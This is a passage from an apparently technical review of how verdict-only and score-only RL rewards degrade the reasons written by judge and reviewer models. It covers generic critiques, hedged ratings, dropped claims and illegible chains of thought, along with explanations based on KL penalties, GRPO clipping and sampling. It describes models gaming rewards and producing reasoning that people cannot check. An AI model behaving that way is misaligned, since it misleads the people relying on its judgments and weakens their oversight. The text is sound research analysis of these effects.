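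The same objection does not apply to the decline. The verdict-only judge was rewarded neither for matching human reasons nor for avoiding them, yet it recovered fewer than before. The drop is also unlikely to be due to chance. If the scores of individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.25, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.011 for 1,000 pairs and 0.025 for 207. The declines of 0.040 and 0.071 are then about 3.6 and 2.9 times their standard errors. By the same estimate, the rise of 0.014 on creative writing could easily be noise, so the combined reward may have prevented a decline outside its training data without producing an improvement. But these estimates account only for the choice of test pairs, and the paper reports just one result for each reward.

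Human reasons are also an incomplete standard. In another example from the paper, two answers described the moves of a video-game character called Valencia. The verdict-only judge scored zero on this pair, although some of its reasons were specific. It flagged the worse answer's misspelling of her name as "Valcia" and another wrong word, but neither error was on the annotators' list. The untrained judge got credit for mentioning that the better answer had a section on unique abilities, while the verdict-only judge got none for writing that this answer "includes all required sections".

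The HelpSteer3 lists contain only problems because GPT-5 was instructed to leave out neutral remarks when building them. A judge trained to match these lists learns to look for faults, which helps explain why one-sided praise almost disappeared. The creative-writing lists also contain strengths, such as an article's clear structure, which may be one reason the training transferred so weakly. Neither set of lists includes people's vague remarks, so the metric compares judges with an edited version of human judgment.

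The decline in rationale consistency alone could mean that the verdict-only judge chose different but equally good reasons. The sorting of reasons by kind makes that unlikely, because it didn't depend on a match with the annotators. A language model assigned the labels, but labeling errors would have to affect the two trained judges very differently to produce a gap between 62.0% and 0.05%. The verdict-only judge's lower accuracy on JudgeBench also suggests that its reasons were worse.

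### Two other studies with HelpSteer3

In January 2026, another Alibaba team reached a similar diagnosis in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a method called RM-NLHF. The team first measured how often a right verdict came with a flawed critique, meaning one that agreed too little with the human critique. On HelpSteer3, this happened in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for RM-R1, a seven-billion-parameter judge trained with a verdict reward. RM-R1 is also much smaller than the other two models, so the reward may not be the cause of its higher rate.

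In one of the paper's examples, a judge model compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It labeled both factually correct and chose one for its better structure. The human reviewer chose the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

The RM-NLHF reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a right one, with a bonus if the critique's main arguments agree well enough with the human critique. A right verdict with poor reasons therefore still earns 1. The RM-NLHF researchers also trained a model to predict the bonus for data without human critiques. With the bonus, their seven-billion-parameter judge was right on 73.8% of HelpSteer3 pairs, compared with 71.3% for the same model without it. Its average over seven benchmarks was 63.4%, compared with 61.6%. (The paper prints 64.8% for the first average, which doesn't match the seven scores in the same row.)

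On the HelpSteer3 validation set, the judge with the bonus used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, while the verdict-only judge used 1,633. The verdict-only judge more often wrote "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful", while the judge with the bonus more often wrote "incorrect", "unrelated" and "unusable". Oddly, "specific" and "detailed" were also more common in the verdict-only critiques, perhaps as words of praise. These results are consistent with the verdict-only judge writing repetitive, generic critiques. However, the count of different words rises with the length of the text. The comparison also has no figure for the model before training, so the verdict reward may have narrowed the judge's vocabulary, the bonus may have widened it, or both.

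Training a chatbot with the RM-NLHF judge whose critiques were rewarded again gave better results than training one with the judge rewarded only for its verdicts. Four judge models compared the two chatbots. On average, they preferred the first chatbot in 52.3% of comparisons and the second in 39.4%, with ties in the rest. The first chatbot also wrote shorter answers, so length does not explain its advantage.

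In October 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues published *EnGRICH*, a larger comparison of judges trained with a verdict-only reward, both of the earlier rewards for reasons, and a new method of their own. Their data contained 60,000 pairs, including 12,000 from HelpSteer3 with human critiques. The table shows the judges' average accuracy over seven benchmarks. Its last column gives the Arena Hard v2 creative-writing scores of a four-billion-parameter chatbot trained with the Gemma judges.

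| Reward | Qwen3-4B judge, accuracy in % | Gemma3-12B judge, accuracy in % | Chatbot, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.9 | 63.1 | 15.2 |
| Verdict only | 65.9 | 67.4 | 19.2 |
| Verdict × reasons | 65.9 | 66.6 | 18.9 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 | 21.4 |

Here, multiplying the verdict reward by a score for reasons did not improve accuracy over the verdict-only reward, and the seven-point advantage in creative writing did not recur. The comparison was uneven, because the combined reward needs human reasons and could use only the 12,000 pairs that had them, while the verdict-only judge trained on all 60,000. Nearly equal accuracy from a fifth of the data might even be evidence for the combined reward. But RM-NLHF used all the pairs and also scored close to the verdict-only judge, slightly higher with one model and slightly lower with the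 other. The large benefits in the two earlier papers may therefore depend on the model, the data or details of the training.

The EnGRICH method uses human critiques to train a helper model that writes a short list of points a good critique should cover. A second helper marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. If m, u and e are the numbers of points with each mark, the critique's score is

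q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

With three points matched, one missing and one incorrect, q is 6/9, or 0.67. A right verdict earns 1 + 0.5q, here 1.33, and a wrong verdict earns 0. If all eight rollouts for a pair reach the wrong verdict, GRPO gets no learning signal, so the judge rewrites one of its critiques using the marked points. The new critique replaces the old one if it leads to the right verdict.

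To find out what the reward for critiques contributed, the EnGRICH researchers removed it and kept the rewriting step. On the HelpSteer3 validation set, agreement with human reasons fell from 18.2 to 14.5 out of 100 for the Qwen judge and from 19.4 to 15.0 for the Gemma judge. The share of right verdicts with a flawed critique rose from 28.1% to 34.2% for Qwen and from 17.1% to 25.8% for Gemma. GPT-5.5 did the scoring without the helper models, although those models had learned from human critiques in the same dataset.

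These differences support the claim that a judge writes better critiques when they are rewarded. They don't measure a decline from the untrained model, because both judges in each comparison had been trained. The judge without the critique reward also got help from human reasons whenever it rewrote a failed critique, so its critiques may have been better than those of a judge rewarded only for its verdicts.

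## What a score-only reward leaves open

A judge model's reasons got worse when the reward depended only on the verdict, but ReviewRL's text hardly changed under a rule-based reward. If training worked perfectly, a score-only reward would make generic reviews more common only if they came with more accurate scores than specific reviews did.

### The ideal result of training

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the standard formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty of weight β:

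π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here y is a complete output for a given input, π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, r(y) is its reward, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r(y)/β), so a high reward matters more when β is small. Korbak and colleagues compare this to Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as new evidence.

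Two outputs with the same reward get the same multiplier, so their relative probabilities stay as they were. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* makes this point about correct answers. Neither paper applies the formula to written analyses, but the step is short. Divide the output into an analysis t and a score s. Under a score-matching reward, r depends only on s, so every analysis that ends in the same score gets the same multiplier. The multiplier then cancels from the probability of an analysis given its score:

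π*(t | s) = π_ref(t, s) exp(r(s)/β) / Σ π_ref(t′, s) exp(r(s)/β) = π_ref(t | s),

where the sum runs over all analyses t′. Among the reviews that rate a paper 6, the ideal policy therefore has the same mix of texts as the reference model. If nine in ten were stock reviews before training, nine in ten are stock reviews afterwards.

The overall mix of specific and generic reviews can still change, because training changes how often each score occurs. Suppose that half of the reference model's reviews of a paper are specific and half are generic, and that the specific ones give the right score 50% of the time and the generic ones 60%. The reward r is 1 for a right score and 0 for a wrong one. If β is 0.5, the multiplier for a right score is exp(r/β) = exp(2), or about 7.39.

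| Type of review | Share before training | Multiplier | Share under the ideal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, right score | 0.250 | 7.39 | 0.409 |
| Specific, wrong score | 0.250 | 1 | 0.055 |
| Generic, right score | 0.300 | 7.39 | 0.491 |
| Generic, wrong score | 0.200 | 1 | 0.044 |

Training raises the share of right scores from 55% to 90% but lowers the share of specific reviews only from 0.50 to 0.46. Among reviews with the right score, the specific share is 0.45 before and after training. A smaller β would eliminate more wrong scores, but it could not push the overall share of specific reviews below 0.45. If specific reviews were more accurate than generic ones, with the two accuracy rates swapped, the specific share would rise to 0.54.

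ReviewRL's nearly unchanged text is consistent with this formula, though its training run was short. The decline in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* is much too large to fit the formula. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. Under the formula, this could happen only if judgments with such reasons had originally been right at least 7.5 times as often as the others. The others would then have been right at most 13% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. This check is rough because the shares are averages over many pairs of answers, but most of the change probably came from differences between real and ideal training.

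### Where real training differs

The formula holds only if training includes a KL penalty, the policy can represent any distribution over texts, and training continues until it reaches the optimum. Real training often does not meet these conditions.

Some trainers leave out the KL penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that without it, every policy that is always right is an equally good solution. Whether training produces generic reviews or careful ones then depends on the starting model and the algorithm. Korbak and colleagues cite studies of translation, summarization and story generation in which maximizing a reward made the text less fluent and less varied.

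Even with a penalty, the model may be unable to represent the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a model that writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, which is true of nine of the 27 possible sequences. The model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it cannot check the last symbol against the first. With β at 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the model can produce by repeating the previous symbol. With β at 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The same model could have stayed much closer to the ideal mix, but only by producing more incorrect sequences.

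Large language models have no such short memory, but the paper argues that they too can learn one correct output much more easily than the right probabilities for all correct outputs. This is a qualitative prediction, not a proof. By analogy, it might be easier for a model to attach a plausible rating to one reusable review than to keep writing varied, specific reviews while rating each paper equally well.

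Training also usually stops before it reaches the optimum, so the result depends on how training proceeds. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, confirm that the ideal policy preserves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded outputs. But they add that methods that train on a model's own samples, including GRPO, tend to concentrate on a subset of those outputs. In a simple test with two separate groups of rewarded actions, GRPO kept both groups whenever there was a KL penalty. When a language model had to find paths through a graph, however, GRPO with a KL penalty used relatively few of the available kinds of route. Adding a reward for taking a different route from the other rollouts increased the variety considerably.

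The KL penalty may not prevent this, partly because it works mainly in one direction. It is large when the policy often writes text that the reference model rarely writes, but it is much less sensitive to text that the policy has stopped writing. *ARMOR* (2026) measured the divergence in both directions. Raising β sharply reduced the divergence that the penalty measures, but the reverse divergence, which is high when the policy drops texts, fell much more slowly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to maximizing expected reward itself and argues that the KL penalty merely counteracts it, and only with careful tuning.

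None of these results implies that the surviving texts are generic, since a policy could also settle on a single specific review for each paper.

### Why a middle rating can earn the most

The reward itself can favor bland ratings, even with perfect training. A model cannot know the human average for a new paper and has to estimate it. Suppose that among papers the model cannot tell apart, the true rating is 4 with probability 0.3, 6 with probability 0.4 and 8 with probability 0.3. Under the Gaussian reward with σ = 1, an error of two points earns 0.135 and an error of four points earns almost nothing. The expected rewards are:

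- always answering 6: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.135 = 0.48
- always answering 4: 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.135 + 0.3 × 0.0003 = 0.35
- answering 4, 6 and 8 as often as they are true: 0.41

Always answering 6 gets the highest reward, although it is wrong for 60% of the papers. The linear reward, which divides the error by 9, gives the same ranking, with 0.87 for always answering 6 and 0.78 for always answering 4.

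A wider Gaussian reward encourages a model to guess a middle rating when the true rating could be either high or low. Suppose the true rating is 4 or 8 with equal probability. With σ = 1, guessing 6 gives an expected reward of only 0.14, while guessing 4 gives 0.50. With σ = 2, guessing 6 gives 0.61 and guessing 4 gives 0.57.

This calculation helps explain why ReviewRL's ratings settled near 6 when training started from a general chat model. It also suggests that hedging on the rating could make the text milder. Under the ideal policy, a review that ends in a 6 reads like the reference model's reviews that end in a 6, and those probably combine mild praise with mild criticism. A paper that deserves a 3 would then get mild criticism along with its inflated rating.

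Hedging is the best strategy only if the model cannot tell the papers apart. If careful reading let the model give the true rating for one paper in five, and it answered 6 for the rest, its average reward would rise from 0.48 to 0.58.

### When the score depends on the analysis

The main argument that an outcome reward can improve analysis is that writing the analysis first can make the score more accurate. A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so an analysis written before the score can influence the score. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that prompting a model to write out its reasoning makes its answers more accurate. In the wheat example, a model whose analysis mentions the neighbouring fields may lower its rating from 7 to 5. If the human reviewers noticed the same problem, this rollout receives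 a higher reward than one that leaves it out.

The formula for the ideal policy includes this effect. Adding up the probabilities of all the scores that can follow an analysis gives

π*(t) ∝ π_ref(t) × average of exp(r(s)/β),

where the average is over the scores that the reference model would give after writing t. Analyses that tend to lead to accurate scores therefore become more common. In the earlier example, the average was 4.19 for specific reviews and 4.83 for generic ones, so specific reviews lost ground. If they had been right 80% of the time instead of 50%, their share would have risen from 0.50 to 0.56.

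The strength of this argument depends on whether the model needs the analysis to find the score. It may be able to estimate the rating well enough from the abstract and the number of experiments, in which case a stock review would end in an equally accurate rating. Even when analysis helps, the reward depends only on the parts that affect the score. Pointing out a mislabeled axis is specific and useful to the paper's authors, but it rarely changes the rating.

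Many current models, including ReviewRL, write a long chain of reasoning before the text intended for the reader. If the model finds a flaw in the paper and decides on a rating during that reasoning, it can leave the flaw out of the review without losing any reward. The argument is therefore stronger for the reasoning than for the review.

A system at LinkedIn avoids this problem because a second model has to make the prediction from the text. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to condense a member's profile, searches and job applications, averaging about 5,000 tokens, into a short summary. A larger model, which the training did not change, then used only the summary and a job posting to predict whether the member would apply.

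Training with a reward of 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one made the summaries more informative. In the paper's example, the untrained model described a system administrator with 3.5 years of experience and a few skills. After training, the summary also included the kinds of jobs the person was applying for, three companies of interest and a focus on monitoring and troubleshooting. LinkedIn then used such summaries as input for a model that predicts clicks. The researchers measured that model's accuracy by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

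| Description of the member | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hand-crafted features | 0.743 |
| Summaries from a prompted model without this training | 0.743 |
| Raw text from all sources, 750 tokens | 0.747 |
| Summaries trained on right or wrong predictions | 0.769 |

In a two-week test on the live site, the trained summaries increased clicks by 1.48% and job applications by 1.2% compared with the hand-crafted features. This is good evidence that a reward based only on a prediction can produce more specific text when the prediction depends on that text. But the model also began to write longer texts and append lists of jobs the member might like, so Arora and colleagues added penalties for exceeding 150 tokens and for extra paragraphs.

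A different reward for the same prediction produced worse summaries. It was based on the predicting model's confidence:

R = log p(yes) − log p(no),

with the sign reversed if the member did not apply. Under this reward, a summary can earn more even when the prediction is already right. Arora and colleagues found that the summaries then concentrated on recent job searches and left out subtler information that hardly affected the model's confidence. In the system administrator's case, the summary repeated that the member's interests were consistent and added, "The relevance score for these job types is extremely high". That sentence would fit almost any member with a recent search history.

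A judge model rated these summaries lower than those produced under the right-or-wrong reward for conciseness (75% versus 94%) and accuracy (84.7% versus 89.5%), but almost the same for coverage of the sources (80.1% versus 80.7%). The evidence for lost detail therefore comes mainly from the researchers' own reading.

### Leaving out claims that might be wrong

Specific statements are more likely to be wrong than general ones. An objection to a particular equation may be mistaken, whereas "the evaluation is somewhat limited" is hard to refute. If a reward penalizes errors but does not reward content, a model can get a higher reward by writing less. The best evidence for this comes from training models to answer questions truthfully. The rewards in that training depend on the quality of the text, so the experiments are only indirect evidence of what a score-matching reward would do.

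Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a strict reward. A language model split each long answer into single claims and checked them against source documents. The answer earned 1 if the sources supported every claim and 0 otherwise. The researchers subtracted up to 0.2 for low information density, to discourage empty answers, and used no KL penalty. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B when only the final answer was checked. The numbers of true claims are the reported number of claims multiplied by the share that were correct.

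| Test | Claims per answer | True claims per answer | Answers without a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts Grounding | 8.5 → 4.5 | 7.1 → 4.2 | 47.1% → 82.4% |
| FactScore | 16.6 → 5.2 | 4.8 → 2.7 | 5.0% → 44.0% |
| LongFact | 22.6 → 11.2 | 20.3 → 10.8 | 38.0% → 74.7% |

The answers became much more reliable but lost about half of their true claims. Part of the drop on FactScore came from the model learning to refuse roughly 30% of the questions. A second model, MiMo-7B, also made fewer claims on all three tests.

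Suppose each claim in an answer has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. An answer with 22 claims is then entirely correct 10% of the time, and one with 11 claims 31% of the time. Leaving out half the claims raises the expected reward by more than 0.2, which would outweigh even the maximum density penalty. In practice errors cluster, so long answers are entirely correct more often than this, but the incentive is still to leave claims out.

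Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe the same problem with a less strict reward, the share of claims that are correct. They write that optimizing only for factuality led to much shorter and less detailed answers, because it is easier to state one correct fact than 50. Their published comparison of rewards does not show this decline. The numbers below are averages over six tests, and the last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

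| Reward | Correct claims, in % | Correct claims per answer | Preferred to the original, in % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Factual precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and number of facts | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

With precision as the only reward, the answers contained more correct facts than before, but GPT-4o judged them worse. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the facts being less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details about his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Most of that answer would fit a question about any immigration attorney, so it was generic despite being long, factual and detailed.

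The reward formula may explain why the answers did not get shorter in this comparison. Chen and colleagues divided the number of correct claims by the total number plus one, to avoid dividing by zero. If every claim is correct, an answer with one claim scores only 0.5, while an answer with 30 scores 0.97. A false claim also lowers the score much less than it does under the all-or-nothing reward, where it cancels the credit for the rest of the answer.

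### Right answers that are hard to check

Text can also deteriorate without becoming vague. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a GPT-4-family model on grade-school mathematics, with a reward for the right final answer and a small KL penalty. The solutions grew longer as the model began to solve each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. Solving a problem more than once may improve accuracy, so the reward could have encouraged some of the extra length, but it is less clear how unintelligible text would help.

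Kirchner and colleagues gave people 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. People judged the original model's solutions reliably but were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions. The decline was largest on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

Later reasoning models show a similar pattern, though the evidence is disputed. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that the open models R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a research note, repeated the R1 test on a different hosting provider. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30, and no example scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original test. Some of the garbled text may therefore have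 come from how the model was run, not from its training.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested whether small language models could finish a problem when given the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning. Across 84,396 reasoning texts from 12 models, the reasoning of more accurate models tended to help the small models slightly less, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came second to last in helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, came first. The models also differ in size, data and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reward.

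Kirchner and colleagues tried to keep solutions readable by training a small verifier model to recognize correct solutions, then rewarding a larger model for solutions that were both correct and convincing to the verifier. They also trained the larger model to write convincing wrong solutions, which made the verifier harder to fool. People could check the resulting correct solutions just as well as they could check the original model's, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

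The tax may be avoidable if one model finds the answer and another explains it. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a solver only for right answers, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The translator got 56.9% of the test problems right, compared with 57.0% for the solver. A single model trained for both goals got only 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this model had no room to reason before writing its solution, which may account for much of the difference. They did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

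## How training drifts towards common words and reusable templates

The judge's reasons in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* changed far more than ideal training would explain. Research on image captions, translation, mathematics and software agents suggests two ways real training could change the text. First, a model learns only from texts it has sampled, which favors wording it already uses often. Second, when all the samples for an input earn the same reward, the score has no influence on the update, which then comes from terms unrelated to the task.

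### Rare wording seldom gets sampled

Suppose a reviewer model mentions the neighbouring fields in 1% of its reviews of the wheat paper and writes "additional experiments would strengthen the claims" in 60%. In a group of eight rollouts, the chance that at least one mentions the fields is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. In the other 92% of groups, the reward cannot make this observation more likely, even if it would have led to a perfect rating. The stock sentence appears in almost every group, so the reward can make it more likely whenever an accurate rating happens to follow it.

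The stock sentence also has an advantage because it fits many papers. A model uses the same parameters for every input, so an update that makes the sentence more likely in a review of one paper may make it more likely in reviews of others. The remark about neighbouring fields benefits little from this effect because it fits almost no other paper.

### Four images with one caption

Image captioning had this problem years before the current evaluator models. *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning* (Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto, 2022) shows four images for which a model wrote exactly the same caption. The caption left out details that set the images apart, such as something being tied or docked. The model didn't use the words "tied" or "docked" in any caption during the evaluation.

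The captioning model first learned to imitate human captions. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for high CIDEr scores, which measure how closely a caption's wording matches captions people wrote for the same image. Honda and colleagues explain the narrow vocabulary by combining two earlier findings. Text-generating models assign most of their probability to words frequent in their training data, and reinforcement learning mainly samples and rewards those words, so over many updates probability moves from rare words to frequent ones.

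To repair the model, the researchers retrained only its last layer, which turns the model's internal representation into word probabilities. They made one pass over human captions, giving more weight to words to which the model had assigned low probability. This took about ten minutes on a single graphics processor.

The table compares three versions of the paper's Transformer model on 5,000 test images. A separate retrieval model measured how specific the captions were by using each one to search for the right image.

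| | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 935 | 753 | 1,964 |
| Distinct captions for 5,000 images | 3,599 | 3,433 | 4,373 |
| Right image ranked first | 26.5% | 26.6% | 33.5% |
| CIDEr | 112.2 | 127.7 | 107.3 |

The repair lowered CIDEr, the score that reinforcement learning had maximized, but this doesn't mean the captions got worse. CIDEr counts exact matches, so a correct but unusual word tends to lower it, and captions by people scored only 88.4. Human raters also compared the original model's captions for 50 images with captions from a model given a slightly different version of the repair. They gave the repaired model 3.34 out of 5 for describing what was characteristic of an image, where 3.00 meant no better than the original. They rated the two models about the same for correctness and fluency.

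The first two columns show the effect of reinforcement learning, which was smaller than that of the repair. It cut the Transformer's vocabulary by about a fifth, yet the retrieval model found the right image just as often. Honda and colleagues also tested two older captioning models. In one, the vocabulary shrank from 689 words to 445 and retrieval fell from 19.0% to 16.3%. In the other, the vocabulary shrank from 878 words to 577, but retrieval fell only from 21.8% to 21.1%. So reinforcement learning narrowed the vocabulary of all three models but made the captions clearly less specific in only one. The repair gave the Transformer about twice as many words as it had before reinforcement learning, so most of the improvement went beyond restoring what that training had removed.

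Unlike a score-matching reward, the captioning reward, CIDEr, depends on the caption's own wording and directly discourages correct words that the human captions don't contain. The captioning results therefore cannot show how much of the narrowing came from sampling and how much from the reward.

### Translation with a constant reward

Honda and colleagues drew on an earlier translation study that came closer to isolating the effect of sampling. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German-to-English model with a reward based on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, and then repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output. The model's BLEU score was 30.31 before reinforcement learning, 30.73 after training with the real reward and 30.72 with the constant one.

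The researchers suspected that the improvement came from a change in how the model spread probability across words. Training with the real reward had reduced average entropy, which measures how even that spread is, from 3.45 to 2.82. Choshen and colleagues call this concentration on the most likely words the peakiness effect.

Even a constant reward can shift a model towards common wordings. The study used REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes each sampled output more likely in proportion to its reward. Suppose a model uses a common wording 80% of the time and a rare one 20% of the time. In about four updates out of five, it samples the common wording and makes it slightly more likely. In the fifth, it samples the rare wording and raises its probability by a larger amount. These changes cancel on average, but most individual updates favor the common wording, and a translation model rarely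 processes exactly the same sentence and partial translation more than a few times, which is too few for the changes to cancel reliably. In simulations that started from a real translation model's probabilities, a single update with a constant reward nearly always increased the total probability of the ten likeliest words.

Other simulations tested how easily a useful reward could promote a better word. If the best word started as the model's second choice, reinforcement learning made it the first choice within 100,000 steps. If it started third or fourth, 100,000 steps were not enough, and words that started lower hardly gained even after a million. This matters because the right word ranked fourth or lower about half the time when the real model's first choice was wrong.

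Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, disputed the claim that the reward hardly mattered. They pointed out that the earlier model had already been trained on similar data, so it had little left to learn from reinforcement learning. When they adapted a translation model to a new collection of texts, real rewards raised its BLEU score from 20.35 to as much as 27.08, while a constant reward left it unchanged. Words that the model had ranked low could also move up, particularly when it sampled more varied outputs.

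Kiegeland and Kreutzer showed that the peakiness effect doesn't explain the better translations, but their results still support its existence. All the versions they trained with reinforcement learning put more probability on the most likely words. In the adaptation experiment, the average probability of the top word rose by 89% with the basic form of the real reward and by 115% with the constant reward.

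The constant-reward result does not apply directly to GRPO, because equal rewards make every advantage zero. Choshen and colleagues similarly found that learning stopped in translation after they subtracted a constant that made the average reward zero. If GRPO favors common wording without guidance from the reward, another mechanism would have to be responsible.

### Coin-toss rewards and the cap in GRPO

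In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Each output earned 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever its answer. The model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded right answers.

Training with random rewards amplified the model's existing habit of writing Python code in its answers, even though it had no way to run the code. The share of answers containing code rose from 65% to as much as 95.6%. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and other answers 35.0%, so making the habit more common improved the overall score. Most Llama and OLMo models had no such habit, and random rewards generally did not help them or made them worse.

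Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a cap in GRPO that limits how much a change in one token's probability can count in an update. With a common setting, a token gets no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%. A token at 50% can rise to 60%, while one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. A token at 90% never reaches the cap, because a 20% increase would take it past 100%. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally on average, but the cap cuts off more of the upward pushes for unlikely tokens, so common wording should gain probability.

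The Interconnects newsletter post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* quotes other researchers who noticed the same asymmetry under ordinary rewards. They found that the samples in some groups became nearly identical, and proposed raising the upper cap so that unlikely tokens could gain more probability.

The cap matters only if a trainer makes several updates from the same batch of rollouts, because no probability has changed at the first update. When Shao and colleagues removed the cap or made a single update per batch, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain. Some runs improved and others got worse by chance.

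Other researchers have disputed this explanation.

- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that random rewards helped the model retrieve answers it had memorized. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly made calculation problems, random rewards brought no meaningful gain.
- Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO with random rewards improved the same Qwen model in one run and made it worse in another. Two algorithms that follow the average effect of the reward more faithfully left its accuracy unchanged.
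- Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that the cap contributed less than a seventeenth as much to the updates as the uncapped part did. It affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and accuracy often improved without it. They also saw gains in a strong Llama-based model. Their explanation is that a model that is already mostly right has less to lose when rewards are random.

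*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, cap settings and models.

The studies agree more on what happens to variety than on why accuracy rises. Chen and colleagues found that under random rewards, the Qwen model's entropy fell steadily with the cap and rose without it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also concludes that the cap favors tokens that are already likely. When Oertell and colleagues tested GRPO on a choice between two equally good actions, it drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not. These results suggest that GRPO, as commonly run, makes already likely outputs even more likely when the reward carries no information.

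A reward for an accurate rating isn't random, but all the phrases in a review share one advantage, so the reward's effect on any single phrase may be close to random. If the cap favors likely tokens in that case, stock phrases should slowly become more common. This is an inference, since none of these studies examined reviews or judgments.

Before verdict-only training, most of the judge's reasons in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* cited concrete evidence. If training had amplified the most common kind of reason, their share would have risen, but it fell. The explanation can therefore hold only for wording. Each evidence-based reason is rare because it belongs to one pair of answers, while "clear" and "comprehensive" suit thousands of pairs. The small vocabulary of the verdict-only judge in the RM-NLHF study would fit this account, although the study has no count from before training.

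### Eight rollouts with the same reward

Equal rewards within a group also cause drift. The table shows groups of eight reviews under the Gaussian reward with σ = 1.

| Human average | The model's ratings | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | eight 6s | 1 each | 0 each |
| 3 | eight 6s | 0.01 each | 0 each |
| 3 | seven 6s and one 5 | 0.01 and 0.14 | −0.38 and +2.65 |
| 6 | seven 6s and one 6.1 | 1 and 0.995 | +0.38 and −2.65 |

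In the second row, all eight reviews miss the human average by three points and get almost no reward, but because their rewards are equal, training doesn't push the model towards a lower rating. This could make a collapse like ReviewRL's hard to escape. Once a model rates nearly every paper 6, the rewards within most groups are equal, even for papers that deserve a 3.

In the last row, a difference of a tenth of a point produces advantages as large as those in the row above, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the model chose 6.1 by chance, GRPO strongly penalizes every sentence of that review for no good reason.

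Equal rewards also become more common as a model improves. If a judge is right with probability p on each of eight independent rollouts, the chance that all eight earn the same reward is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is about 6% when p is 0.7, 43% when it is 0.9 and 66% when it is 0.95. So a judge that is reliably right gets little further guidance from the reward, whatever reasons it gives for its verdicts.

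When all the advantages are zero, only the regularization terms still act on the model. These include the KL penalty and, in some trainers, an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more outputs. *RAGEN-2*, published in April 2026, argues that such terms can gradually make a model's reasoning depend less on its input.

### Measuring whether reasoning depends on the input

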